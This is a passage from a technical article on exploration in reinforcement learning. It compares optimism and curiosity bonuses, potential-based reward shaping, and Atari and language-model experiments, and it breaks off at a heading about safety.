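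But a caterpillar that finds the bush empty can go back. If the bush has food, the caterpillar stays there and gets 150/0.05 = 3,000. If not, it gets nothing for one step, loses 5 returning and then eats weed, for a total of 0 − 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420 = 374. The average is 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 = 637, so setting out from the weed is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 = 600. That is more than the 420 from staying, so the caterpillar should explore.

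This calculation contains neither a bonus nor a hopeful belief. The caterpillar knows the bush is probably empty, but goes because it can change its plan after looking. If the chance of food were below about 2.8 percent, it would stay on the weed. Under R-max, it would go to the untried bush in either case.

The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) turns this reasoning into an ordinary planning problem. Each state combines the agent's physical state with its history, which is everything it has observed so far. Sitting on the weed without knowing about the bush is one state, and sitting there knowing that the bush is empty is another. The history and the prior together determine the agent's beliefs, which determine the rewards and transitions it should expect. The Bayes-optimal agent follows the best policy in the BAMDP.

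The difficulty is the number of histories. An agent with two actions, each with two possible outcomes, has four possible histories after one step and about a trillion after 20. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that this exponential growth makes exact solutions intractable for large problems. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, list bandits as an exception, because a method called the Gittins index solves them exactly. They also show that planning is easier when an agent can resolve its uncertainty quickly, as the caterpillar does with one bite of the bush, because ordinary planning is enough from then on. For other problems, researchers have proposed many approximations, including Kolter and Ng's 1/n bonus.

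### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a BAMDP state into two parts:

value of information = V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)

value of opportunity = V\*(s, h₀)

V\* is the Bayes-optimal agent's expected return, s is the physical state, h is the history so far and h₀ is the history at the start. The value of opportunity is what the state is worth to an agent that has learned nothing yet. The value of information is what the agent's experience adds to that worth.

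For the caterpillar on the weed, the value of opportunity is 600. If it knew that the bush had food, its prospects would be worth −5 + 0.95 × 3,000 = 2,845, so the value of information would be 2,245. If it knew that the bush was empty, its prospects would be worth 420, so the value of information would be −180. A single piece of news can have a negative value because this definition also counts how good the news is. The average over both cases is about 62, and for an ideal agent this average is never negative. Watching a noisy TV adds to the history but doesn't help the agent earn anything, so its value of information is zero.

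Ordinary learning algorithms can get both parts wrong. They usually plan as if they will learn nothing more, like the caterpillar that stayed on the weed, so they underestimate the value of information. They also start with arbitrary estimates of what each place is worth. Lidayan and colleagues classify bonuses and penalties by which of these two errors each one corrects.

| Added reward | Estimated value of information | Estimated value of opportunity |
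|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, prediction error, information gain | Raises it | No effect |
| Optimism bonus | Raises it | Raises it |
| Empowerment | Raises it | Lowers it where the agent could lose control |
| Reward for being near the goal | No effect | Raises it |
| Penalty for surprise | No effect | Lowers it where events are unpredictable |

The table puts optimism and curiosity in different rows, but they differ in one component rather than in kind. Both rows raise the value of information, and both components are amounts of expected task reward. The rows also overlap, because the same number can belong in either one depending on why a designer chose it. The paper's examples of an optimism bonus include the variance reward of Sorg and colleagues, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n under a common prior. Its examples of a count bonus include the pseudo-count method of Bellemare and colleagues,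 whose bonus has the same form.

The second component affects the size of the bonus. If the far orchard might yield 500 kilograms a step instead of 5, an optimism bonus has to be 100 times as large to cover what the robot could be missing. A novelty reward has no such link to the task, although designers create one when they tune its weight by trial and error.

### Payments that cancel out

Even a bonus that tracks the value of information can distort an agent's final behaviour if the agent keeps collecting it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) works out which added rewards avoid this. Klassen's 2016 slides of the same title illustrate the problem with a bicycle that has to pass through a row of places to reach a goal worth 100 points. The bicycle loses 1 point per step. If the designers add 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward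 and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into a similar problem in 1998, when their bicycle-riding agent drove in circles around its starting point.

The remedy is to take back 3 for every step away from the goal. In general, the designers give each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how desirable it is, and add

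F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when the agent moves from s to s′. Over three steps, the discounted payments add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. Over an endless run with bounded potentials, the last term shrinks to zero and only −Φ₀ remains. The agent can't change Φ₀, because it is the potential of the state it started in. The best policy for the task is therefore still the best policy with the added rewards. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that with any other kind of added reward, the best policy can be worse at the original task, unless the designers know more about the world.

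In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that a Q-learning agent given this form of reward learns exactly as it would without it if its action values in each state s had started higher by Φ(s). Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a table of these values. If the potential is 50 everywhere and γ is 0.9, the added reward is 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 on every step. An agent that starts with estimates of zero and loses 5 per step behaves just like one that starts with estimates of 50 and loses nothing. The penalty makes each action the agent tries look worse than the untried ones, which is how optimistic initial values cause exploration.

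### Potentials that depend on what the agent has seen

A potential that depends only on the current state can't reward learning, because the state is the same before and after the agent learns something. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential φ depend on the whole history:

F = γφ(history now) − φ(history one step ago)

Suppose an agent faces 100 levers and φ is the number of different levers it has pulled so far. With γ = 0.9 and 20 levers tried, the bonus for pulling an old lever is 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, while the bonus for pulling a new one is 0.9 × 21 − 20 = −1.1. The bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher than for an old one. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull adds −10, so the bonus no longer favours any lever.

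The terms telescope as before, so the added rewards sum to a constant over the agent's whole lifetime. The bonus therefore doesn't change which learning algorithm is best. Such a bonus gives an ideal agent no reason to explore differently, so it can help only agents that fall short of the ideal.

Most designers care about a different question, which is whether the policy the agent ends up with is good at the task. In an episode of N steps, the agent's total is

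task return − φ(at the start) + γᴺ · φ(at the end)

Only the last term can favour one policy over another. If φ never decreases and has an upper limit, then for any ε > 0, the total remaining rise in φ eventually falls below ε. From then on, a policy that maximises the combined reward must be within ε of the best policy for the task. The proof assumes that episodes have equal length, or that the agent receives the remaining rewards when an episode ends early. It doesn't establish how long this takes or that the agent will find such a policy.

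Lidayan and colleagues say that count-based rewards naturally fit this class. The number of different places visited fits if there are finitely many places. But the usual 1/√n bonus doesn't fit as it stands, because its total grows without limit.

### Levers, bandits and a car

In the first experiment, one of the 100 levers gave a reward of 10 and the rest gave nothing. All the agents used deep Q-learning with some random exploration, and each condition had 32 runs. Agents with the distinct-lever potential tried more levers on average than agents without a bonus, and they still learned to pull the rewarded lever every time. A third group received a bonus for variety, equal to ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls. With natural logarithms, ten different pulls give a bonus of about 23 per step, which is more than the rewarded lever gives. These agents kept switching between the rewarded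 lever and others.

In the first experiment, the harmful bonus measured something different and also wasn't in potential form. The second experiment separated these two changes. It used meta-reinforcement learning, in which one algorithm trains another to learn well across many related tasks. Each task had two slot machines, one that paid 90 percent of the time and one that paid 10 percent, and the learner had ten pulls to find and use the better one.

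Without a bonus, early versions of the learner explored too much. Lidayan and colleagues therefore rewarded exploitation, using the number of pulls of whichever machine had paid first. When they used this number as a potential, training reached low regret sooner and could still reach the best strategy. When they used it as a direct reward, learners stuck with the first machine to pay, even when it was the bad one, and never reached the lowest regret. These learners needed to explore less, which neither an optimism bonus nor a curiosity reward encourages.

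The third experiment used Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task from Hou and colleagues' tests. Each step costs 1 until the car reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. The car has to back up the opposite slope first, so its distance from the lowest point is a natural thing to reward. The researchers compared three ways of doing this over ten runs each:

- A direct reward for the current distance made the car climb higher early in training, but it then learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the payments.
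- The current distance as a potential left the best policy intact but didn't help, perhaps because the car had to pay the reward back whenever it rolled downhill.
- The greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, got the car to the goal sooner and didn't distort the final policy.

The greatest distance reached so far works as a potential because it never falls and the track's width limits it. But it is a good measure of useful learning only because the designers knew how the car could reach the goal. The guarantee about the final policy covers any potential that meets the conditions, even a useless one, but the speed of learning depends on choosing a good one.

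### Curiosity in potential form

Prediction error is harder to convert because it can rise and fall. Lidayan and colleagues split it into two potentials. The first, which depends on the current state, is a fixed model's error there, much as in RND. The second, which depends on the history, is the best accuracy the agent's world model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching television can't keep improving that accuracy, so the agent can't keep collecting reward by watching.

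They tested this on a row of eight states with a reward at the far end. In two states near the start, the agent could "watch TV", an action that moved it at random between the two. With a large enough weight on ordinary prediction error, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and earned almost no task reward. With the converted reward, the agent found the far end sooner than one with no bonus and learned to collect the reward there.

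The test supports the claim that the conversion removes the trap, but it is weaker evidence about exploration. The researchers set the fixed model's errors by hand to 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four. The first potential therefore rose towards the reward, giving the agent guidance it wouldn't have in a new world.

Converting curiosity has proved harder in large games. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that lets the agent collect curiosity rewards during an episode and subtracts them at the end. It worked in small grid worlds. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it with RND in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent never earned any task reward. The final penalty has to make up for discounting, so it grows exponentially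 with the length of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a curiosity reward of 1 at the start leads to a penalty of about 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

They also tried lowering the weight on RND to zero by the middle of training. Performance was good at first but fell rapidly as the weight approached zero, and it never recovered. Their own method changes the curiosity reward only when it would alter which actions look better or worse than the agent's current policy for the task. A version that phased in these corrections earned significantly more than plain RND over 20 runs. They didn't test the form Lidayan and colleagues propose, which doesn't subtract everything at the end of an episode because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one.

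### Where the ideal agent fails

If bonuses only stand in for the value of information, then we should judge them against the Bayes-optimal agent. But, as Kolter and Ng noted, that agent may never find the best policy for its world. With a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.95, which makes the distant future count for less, staying on the weed is worth 105 to the caterpillar and exploring about 100. So the caterpillar stays, and one time in ten it misses a bush seven times as good.

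A bad prior can do more damage. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers every world that a computer could simulate. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior under which the agent believes that any departure from a chosen policy will probably lead to zero reward forever. In one version, the agent gives this belief a probability of 91 percent, so it expects departing to be worth at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. It never departs from the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from following it. It also never finds out that the belief is false, because an agent that follows the policy would observe the same things whether the belief was true or false.

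Leike and Hutter suggest two remedies, optimism and an added exploration component similar to that of agents that seek knowledge for its own sake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds Thompson sampling as a third. This is awkward for the view that bonuses merely approximate the ideal, because here curiosity and optimism both correct a fault in it. A supporter can reply that the prior is absurd and that a sensible one would make exploration worthwhile. But designers rarely know whether their prior is sensible, and MBIE-EB's guarantee doesn't require a prior.

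The view is also hard to test, because nobody can calculate the value of information in a large problem. After an experiment, one can attribute any success or failure to how well the bonus tracked that value. The account makes firmer predictions in small worlds such as the caterpillar's, and it explains why a noisy TV is a trap. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that designing a suitable bonus for a new task is still a manual process.

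### Exploration without a bonus

Training may produce something like the ideal agent without anyone calculating the value of information. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to choose among three slot machines, using only the task reward. New machines replaced the old ones after a random number of rounds. The model's score, on a scale from 0 for random choice to 1 for perfect knowledge, depended on how long the machines stayed.

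| Average rounds with the same machines | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

The agent did well when knowledge stayed useful for longer, as one would expect from the value of information. When its memory held only 32 tokens (the units of text it reads), its score fell to about zero.

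Another result doesn't fit this explanation. When Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent to maximize reward in the current round only, it still explored the slot machines about as well. Information has no value to an agent that ignores all later rounds, so something else must have caused the exploration. The researchers suggest that the model's estimates vary in a way that resembles Thompson sampling, but they don't establish this. In a grid world with longer tasks, training the agent to value later rounds did help, raising the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

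The researchers also trained the agent on data recorded from random actions, so it didn't have to gather its own, and they filled its memory with random experience before each test. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to explore new versions of a familiar task without a bonus, but not that it could find a rare reward that random actions would miss.

### Does human curiosity serve future reward?

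Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, make a similar argument about people. They propose that people are curious about whatever would most improve their ability to respond correctly in the future. In their model, p is the probability that a person will need to know something and h is the number of times the person has already encountered it. The person's confidence is 1 − e^(−h), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Curiosity is the gain in expected future success from a little more exposure:

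curiosity = p · e^(−h)

If everything is equally likely to be needed, curiosity is highest for things the person has never seen, as with a novelty reward. But the things we meet most are often the things we will need most. If the probability of need, p, is proportional to past exposure, h, then curiosity is proportional to h · e^(−h). It is zero for something new, highest at h = 1, where confidence is 63 percent, and low again for familiar things. This resembles a reward for learning progress. Novelty and learning-progress rewards, which seem to compete, therefore follow from the same goal in different environments.

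To test this, they recruited 298 people online and asked them to rate their confidence and curiosity about 40 trivia questions. Participants could then reveal answers, which took ten seconds each, before a quiz that paid 8 cents for each correct answer. One group knew that the quiz was more likely to include questions they had felt confident about, and the other knew that the questions would be random. As predicted, the first group mostly revealed answers they were moderately confident about, while the second group were more likely to reveal an answer the less confident they were about it.

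The money makes the result harder to interpret. Participants had a financial reason to look up the answers they expected to need, so the quiz shows that people search sensibly for useful information, but not necessarily out of curiosity. Before the quiz, when no answer was worth money, both groups rated themselves most curious about questions they were moderately confident about. Dubey and Griffiths also excluded 78 people who had revealed fewer than 3 or more than 37 answers, which may have removed some of the least and most curious.

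Even if curiosity exists because it serves future reward, a curious person need not be seeking that reward. People like sweet food because sugar supplied energy to their ancestors, yet they enjoy sweeteners that supply almost none. In a related proposal from 2009, which Lidayan and colleagues discuss, Singh, Lewis and Barto suggested that evolution favours whatever rewards lead to the greatest fitness across the environments an animal is likely to meet. Such a reward can be useful on average and still lead to poor choices in an unusual environment. This may be why some people in the experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues kept exploring when they had nothing left to gain.

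The same distinction applies to artificial agents. A designer may add a novelty reward only because it usually helps with the task, but an agent trained on the sum of the two rewards will give up task reward whenever it gains more novelty reward in return. If the novelty reward is in potential form, with an upper limit on the potential, the agent eventually stops gaining from that trade.

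## What happens when trained agents are given these bonuses?

Designers seldom put a bonus in potential form. Most add it directly to the reward, tune its weight and check whether the agent scores higher. If the theory is right, optimistic and curious agents should search much the same places when rewards are rare, and a bonus that ignores the task should waste the agent's time when rewards are frequent. The first large tests used Atari games, and since 2024 researchers have also tried both kinds of bonus on language models.

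### Montezuma's Revenge

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors, and hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. Bellemare and colleagues chose it and four other games in which ε-greedy agents explore badly. They gave a deep Q-learning agent the bonus

0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01)

where N̂ is the pseudo-count of the current screen. The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite. A screen with a pseudo-count of zero earns 0.5, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earns 0.005. The weight of 0.05 came from a coarse search, not from a confidence interval.

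There were five trials per game. In one game, where most published agents had scored close to zero, the agent learned to pass consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The bonus also helped A3C, a different learning algorithm, on a set of 60 games. The number of games in which A3C failed to score at least 50 percent better than random play fell from 15 without the bonus to 10 with it.

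Bellemare and colleagues also tested the older form of optimism, high initial values. These helped in Freeway, but in the other four games the agent did about as well as one with neither optimism nor a bonus. This is a rare direct test of an optimistic starting belief against a bonus given as reward, and the bonus did much better. But high initial values are a weak form of optimism here, because a neural network soon loses them for places the agent hasn't visited.

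Burda and colleagues then tested RND, first with only the novelty reward. The agent still found more than half of the rooms, and in one run it found 21. In four of the five runs with the best setting, its highest score was 6,700, although it never received the points as reward. To reach new rooms, it had to pick up keys and open doors, which also earn points. This fits the prediction that looking for anything new and looking for reward lead to the same places when rewards are rare.

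With the task reward added, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. The table compares average scores at the end of training. For the prediction-error column, Burda and colleagues changed only the predictor's target, from random features of the current observation to random features of the next one.

| Game | No bonus | RND | Prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
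| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in three of the six games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the prediction-error reward ended up going back and forth between two rooms, an example of the noisy-TV problem. Because of sticky actions, it could never predict which room it would be in next. The gap between these two curiosity rewards is larger than the gap between RND and no bonus.

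The scores of 8,152 and 6,600 don't show that RND explores better than pseudo-counts. The RND agents trained on 1.97 billion frames, about 20 times as many as the pseudo-count agents, and used a different learning algorithm. They also used a discount factor of 0.999 for the task reward, and Burda and colleagues found that raising it from 0.99 was enough on its own to greatly improve the score.

RND also has a weakness that more frames may not fix. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent must save two keys and walk past doors it could open for an immediate reward. The novelty reward was too small to make up for the rewards it gave up, and the agent rarely found the right strategy by chance.

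### The same agent with different bonuses

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed most of these differences. They tested each bonus with the same agent, Rainbow, trained it for 200 million frames and tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. The bonuses were 1/√N̂ from pseudo-counts, RND, and ICM, which rewards errors in predicting learned features of the next screen. For comparison, they also ran two methods without bonuses, ε-greedy and NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights.

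In Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy did poorly. Every other method consistently reached 2,500 points, and pseudo-counts with the 2016 density model reached 5,000, matching the newer bonuses. The formula from the optimism tradition therefore did at least as well as the curiosity rewards when both used the same learner and amount of training.

The bonuses' advantage did not extend to the other hard games. In five of six, they did no better than ε-greedy, which clearly beat them in Gravitar. A method's score in Montezuma's Revenge did not predict its score elsewhere. Taïga and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent progress in these games came from better learning algorithms rather than better exploration.

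They also tested five games that researchers traditionally use for tuning, four of them easy to explore. Pseudo-counts lowered the score in all but Seaquest, while RND and ICM matched ε-greedy but never beat it. This supports the prediction that a bonus unrelated to the task does harm when the task reward already guides the agent. It also shows that a bonus can do harm even when its formula comes from optimism, since the pseudo-count bonus ignores whether an unfamiliar screen could lead to more points. The harm may also come from the tuning, since a bonus weight that suits a game with almost no rewards can be too large for one with many.

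The comparison has two limits. It tested RND without techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical, although those techniques might have helped the other bonuses too. It also gave agents every bonus as a reward, so it compares bonus formulas and doesn't test optimism as a belief about the task.

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!. It trained a family of policies that gave different weights to a novelty reward partly based on RND. UCB, an optimistic selection rule, chose among these policies based on the points they earned, and so controlled how much the agent relied on curiosity.

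### Why language models stop exploring

Developers often train a language model on mathematics by having it write several solutions to each problem and rewarding those whose final answer is correct. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares each solution's reward with the average for that problem and makes those above average more likely. If every solution is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

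The usual measure of diversity is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose an untrained model solves one problem half the time and another 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 95 percent of the time and never solves the second. Training has raised its average pass@1 from 27.5 to 47.5 percent but lowered its average pass@64 from 98 to 50 percent, because the model no longer produces the rare solution to the second problem.

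Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that this loss already occurs on the training problems. They compared the solutions a model wrote during training with the same number from the untrained model. The model in training solved problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer than the untrained model. It also gave fewer different answers to problems it had not yet solved, because rewarding it for settling on one correct answer to some problems had made it settle on fewer answers to the others.

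### Counting final answers

Two solutions to the same problem almost never match word for word, so counting whole solutions would make every one look new. Song and colleagues count final answers instead. Even with many samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average. The bonus is

min(1, 1/√N(x,a))

where N(x,a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to problem x during training. To stop the model from collecting the bonus by attaching an odd answer to unchanged reasoning, they let the training update affect only the reasoning.

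Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with what they call a UCB-style bonus, which has the same form as the count bonus in MBIE-EB. The bonus reliably helped the models solve more training problems, but it didn't reliably improve their results on new ones. The researchers suggest this is because the bonus keeps rewarding a model for repeating answers it has already found to be wrong, even though one check settles whether a mathematical answer is right.

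Their remedy, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a bonus of 0.5 the first time it appears, zero the fourth time and −0.25 the sixteenth time. If every answer in a group is correct, the bonus is zero, so the model isn't penalised for consistently answering correctly. A second method, Batch, ignores history and penalises each answer in proportion to how many others in the current group match it.

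The evaluation used competition problems from MATH-500, AIME 2024 and 2025, and AMC23, with three random seeds. UCB-Con and Batch beat plain GRPO at nearly every k from 1 to 32. UCB-Con usually had the best accuracy, while Batch kept more diversity at the end of training. In groups of eight answers to unsolved problems, the Qwen model gave on average 4.8 different answers with GRPO, 4.9 with UCB-Con and 5.4 with Batch.

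A count over all of training can therefore improve accuracy while hardly changing the variety of answers at any one time. In the extreme case, a model could maximise its count bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times in a row. It could maximise the Batch bonus by giving the same eight different answers every time, without ever finding a new one. Classical optimism is designed to find one best policy, so variety is no longer needed once that policy is found, but it remains useful to a developer who plans to sample many solutions.

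Song and colleagues also studied a simplified bandit with many solutions and few answers. The worst-case regret can still grow with the number of solutions, even when solutions are known to share answers. The regret depends on the much smaller number of answers only if learning from one solution also changes how the model treats others with the same answer. Language models probably generalise this way to some extent, but the theorem assumes it.

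### Two bonuses called curiosity

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, use the model's own uncertainty instead of counts. Their simpler bonus is the average surprise of the model at the words it has just written:

B = −(1/T) · Σ ln π(word t | everything before it)

Here π is the probability the model gave to each of the T words or word fragments. The bonus is 0.11 if each probability is 0.9, and 0.69 if each is 0.5. It raises the reward for correct solutions to which the model gave a low probability. Wrong solutions also get the bonus, but it is smaller for wrong solutions with high probability, so training discourages those more strongly.

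Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 problems. Its average accuracy over four sets of competition problems was 48.2 percent with GRPO and 50.6 percent with the bonus. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, pass@16 rose from 41.9 to 48.5 percent, equivalent to solving two more problems.

This bonus measures how unlikely the model's own choice was, whereas the usual curiosity rewards measure how poorly the model predicted the world or how much it learned. A model can always write something improbable, so the bonus won't necessarily fade on its own. Dai and colleagues limit it to a fraction of the task reward and reduce its weight during training. Without that reduction, average accuracy was 48.2 percent, the same as with no bonus. Reducing the weight linearly gave 48.7 percent, and reducing it along a cosine curve gave 49.7 percent. Keeping the weight high for early exploration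 and then abruptly removing the bonus worked best, at 50.6 percent. These differences are small, and the paper compares the schedules on only one model.

The other bonus from Dai and colleagues works with PPO, an algorithm that trains a critic to predict whether an unfinished solution will turn out correct. They give the critic several output heads, train each on a different sample of the data and use the standard deviation of the heads' predictions as the bonus. Average accuracy rose from 46.5 percent to 48.6 percent with 16 heads, but only to 46.6 percent with two.

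Although Dai and colleagues call this curiosity too, the formula belongs to optimism. They prove that in linear MDPs the disagreement estimates

√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

This is the square root of E3B's elliptical bonus, with Λ in place of C. LSVI-UCB, a standard optimistic algorithm, uses it as its margin. The heads also disagree about the task reward, which a novelty reward's predictor does not estimate. The average disagreement fell steadily during training, as a count bonus would.

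Dai and colleagues weaken the match by capping the bonus at a fraction of the advantage, which is how much better or worse a step looks than expected. If the cap is a quarter, a step with an advantage of −1 can rise to −0.75 at most. In UCB1, a large enough margin can lift a poor-looking option above the best-looking one, as it did for machine B. The cap makes training more stable but prevents the bonus from doing the same.

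### Variety in the model's hidden states

Before settling on these bonuses, Dai and colleagues tried counting whole solutions. They turned each solution into a list of numbers, grouped similar lists into cells and counted visits to each cell. Most solutions fell into the same few cells, so nearly all looked equally familiar. They attributed this to the lists not capturing differences in reasoning. They also judged that elliptical bonuses would take too much computation.

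Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, made elliptical bonuses work. They average the model's last-layer activations over a whole solution and compress them to 512 numbers. Averaging over all the words was more than twice as efficient as using the last word alone. For each problem, the reward for solution i is

correctness + β · hᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ hᵢ

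where hᵢ holds those 512 numbers and Σ is E3B's matrix C, built from the solutions in the current group instead of the states in an episode. If seven of eight solutions have identical features and the eighth has entirely different ones, each of the seven earns about 1/7 and the eighth about 1.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus. On AIME 2024, 80 attempts by the new model were as likely to include a correct answer as 256 attempts by a model trained with GRPO alone. On MATH and the easier school problems in GSM8K, the bonus also preserved or improved pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) at large k, with little loss at small k. The new model's solutions were less probable under the original model, which suggests that training did more than make already likely solutions more likely.

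They describe the bonus as a measure of novelty and diversity, based on linear regression theory. The description fits, but the link to optimism is weaker than the formula suggests. Σ is reset for every group of eight solutions, so a method the model has used 10,000 times earns the full bonus if it is rare in the current group, even though an optimistic agent would no longer be uncertain about it.

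A separate experiment used the bonus without training. From a large pool of finished solutions, the program repeatedly picked the one least like those it had already picked. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this improved the number of checks needed to find a correct solution by more than 50 percent on four of the five task sets. Weaker models gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed when the researchers made the model's word choices much more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent solutions look novel without being more likely to be correct, which would be a text version of the noisy TV.

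### Optimism inside the training objective

The clearest case of optimism comes from training on preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a judge picks the better of two responses, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. It also holds the model close to a fixed reference model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add one term to the quantity that training minimises:

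α · Σ ln π(reference response)

The sum runs over responses that the reference model has written, and α sets the strength of the optimism. The term makes those responses less likely, which looks like a reward for novelty. Xie and colleagues show why it is also a belief about reward. For the best policy, the value V of a prompt satisfies

V = r − β · ln(π / π_ref)

where r is the response's reward, π and π_ref are its probabilities under the model and the reference model, and β here sets how closely training holds the two together. Suppose β is 0.1 and a response worth 0.5 is equally likely under both. Then V is 0.5. If training halves the response's probability, V rises to 0.57. Moving probability away from familiar responses therefore amounts to expecting that something better exists, while the ordinary DPO term keeps that expectation consistent with the judge's choices.

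They also prove that ordinary DPO can fail to find the best response if the reference model almost never gives it, even if DPO keeps collecting new preferences. In their two-response example with β at 0.01, DPO can remain clearly worse than the best policy for about 134,000 rounds. The optimistic version, XPO, avoids this exponential delay under standard assumptions, though the proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a difficult objective.

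In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with and without the bonus. The version with the bonus, XPO, scored 29.4 against 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 against 24.9 on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality. On the math test GSM8K, it scored 76.0 against 72.9. They warn that different random seeds can change the chat results by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead. They report no measure of diversity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model explored more widely.

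### What the names hide

The names in these papers are a poor guide to the formulas.

| Bonus | The researchers' name for it | What earns it | What the formula measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer counts (Song and colleagues) | UCB, a form of optimism | Answers the model has rarely given in training | Novelty, because one check settles an answer |
| Surprise at own words (Dai and colleagues) | Curiosity | Solutions the model found unlikely | Improbable choices, whether or not anything is left to learn |
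| Critic disagreement (Dai and colleagues) | Curiosity | Steps whose success is uncertain | Uncertainty about task reward, as in optimism |
| Hidden states (Tuyls and colleagues) | Novelty and diversity | Solutions unlike others in the group | Variety within the group |
| XPO term (Xie and colleagues) | Optimism | Moving away from the reference model's responses | A hopeful belief about reward |

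Researchers in 2026 still group optimism bonuses with novelty bonuses. *LAD* (2026) lists the two together and objects that many of them need compute-heavy uncertainty estimates or extra models. It replaces the bonus with a training objective that matches a distribution of solutions, so the model doesn't concentrate on the single best one. *OrderGrad* (2026) likewise groups UCB-style bonuses with novelty scores from hidden states as responses to the loss of diversity. These researchers care less about the distinction than about whether a method keeps the model from repeating itself.

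### A comparison that would settle more

The language-model results don't show that curiosity achieves anything a task-scoped bonus can't. Dai and colleagues' surprise bonus raised accuracy by 2.4 points and their critic-disagreement bonus raised it by 2.1, but they added the first to GRPO and the second to PPO, so the similar gains are little evidence of which is better. None of the four papers on language models tests a bonus derived from optimism against a standard curiosity reward with everything else the same. All four used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for their training experiments, and the gains may not carry over to much larger ones.

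Few studies directly compare optimism bonuses with curiosity bonuses. Taïga and colleagues come closest in Atari, but their pseudo-count is an optimism bonus only in form. The robot experiments with LOVE compared uncertainty about task reward with uncertainty about events, but LOVE also had a better model of the world. VBE and RND were also tested on the same task, but their bonuses differed both in what they measured and in where they entered the calculation.

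A fair comparison would use the same learning algorithm, the same amount of data, and the same features to judge which situations are similar. The bonuses would enter at the same place and have the same average size at each stage of training. Each bonus would get the same number of tuning runs and be tested on tasks not used for tuning, since the Atari results show how misleading a single game can be. The comparison would include rare and frequent task rewards and a source of useless noise.

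A convenient first test would compare two versions of the critic with 16 heads. The heads would predict whether a solution will be correct in one version, and the outputs of a fixed random network in the other, as RND's predictor does. Both versions would use the heads' disagreement as the bonus, so they would differ only in what the heads are uncertain about. The theory of Zanger and colleagues suggests that the two bonuses would be nearly proportional for very wide networks. If one version still solved more problems, the advantage would have to come from what real networks learn about the task.

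## Is exploring by optimism any safer?

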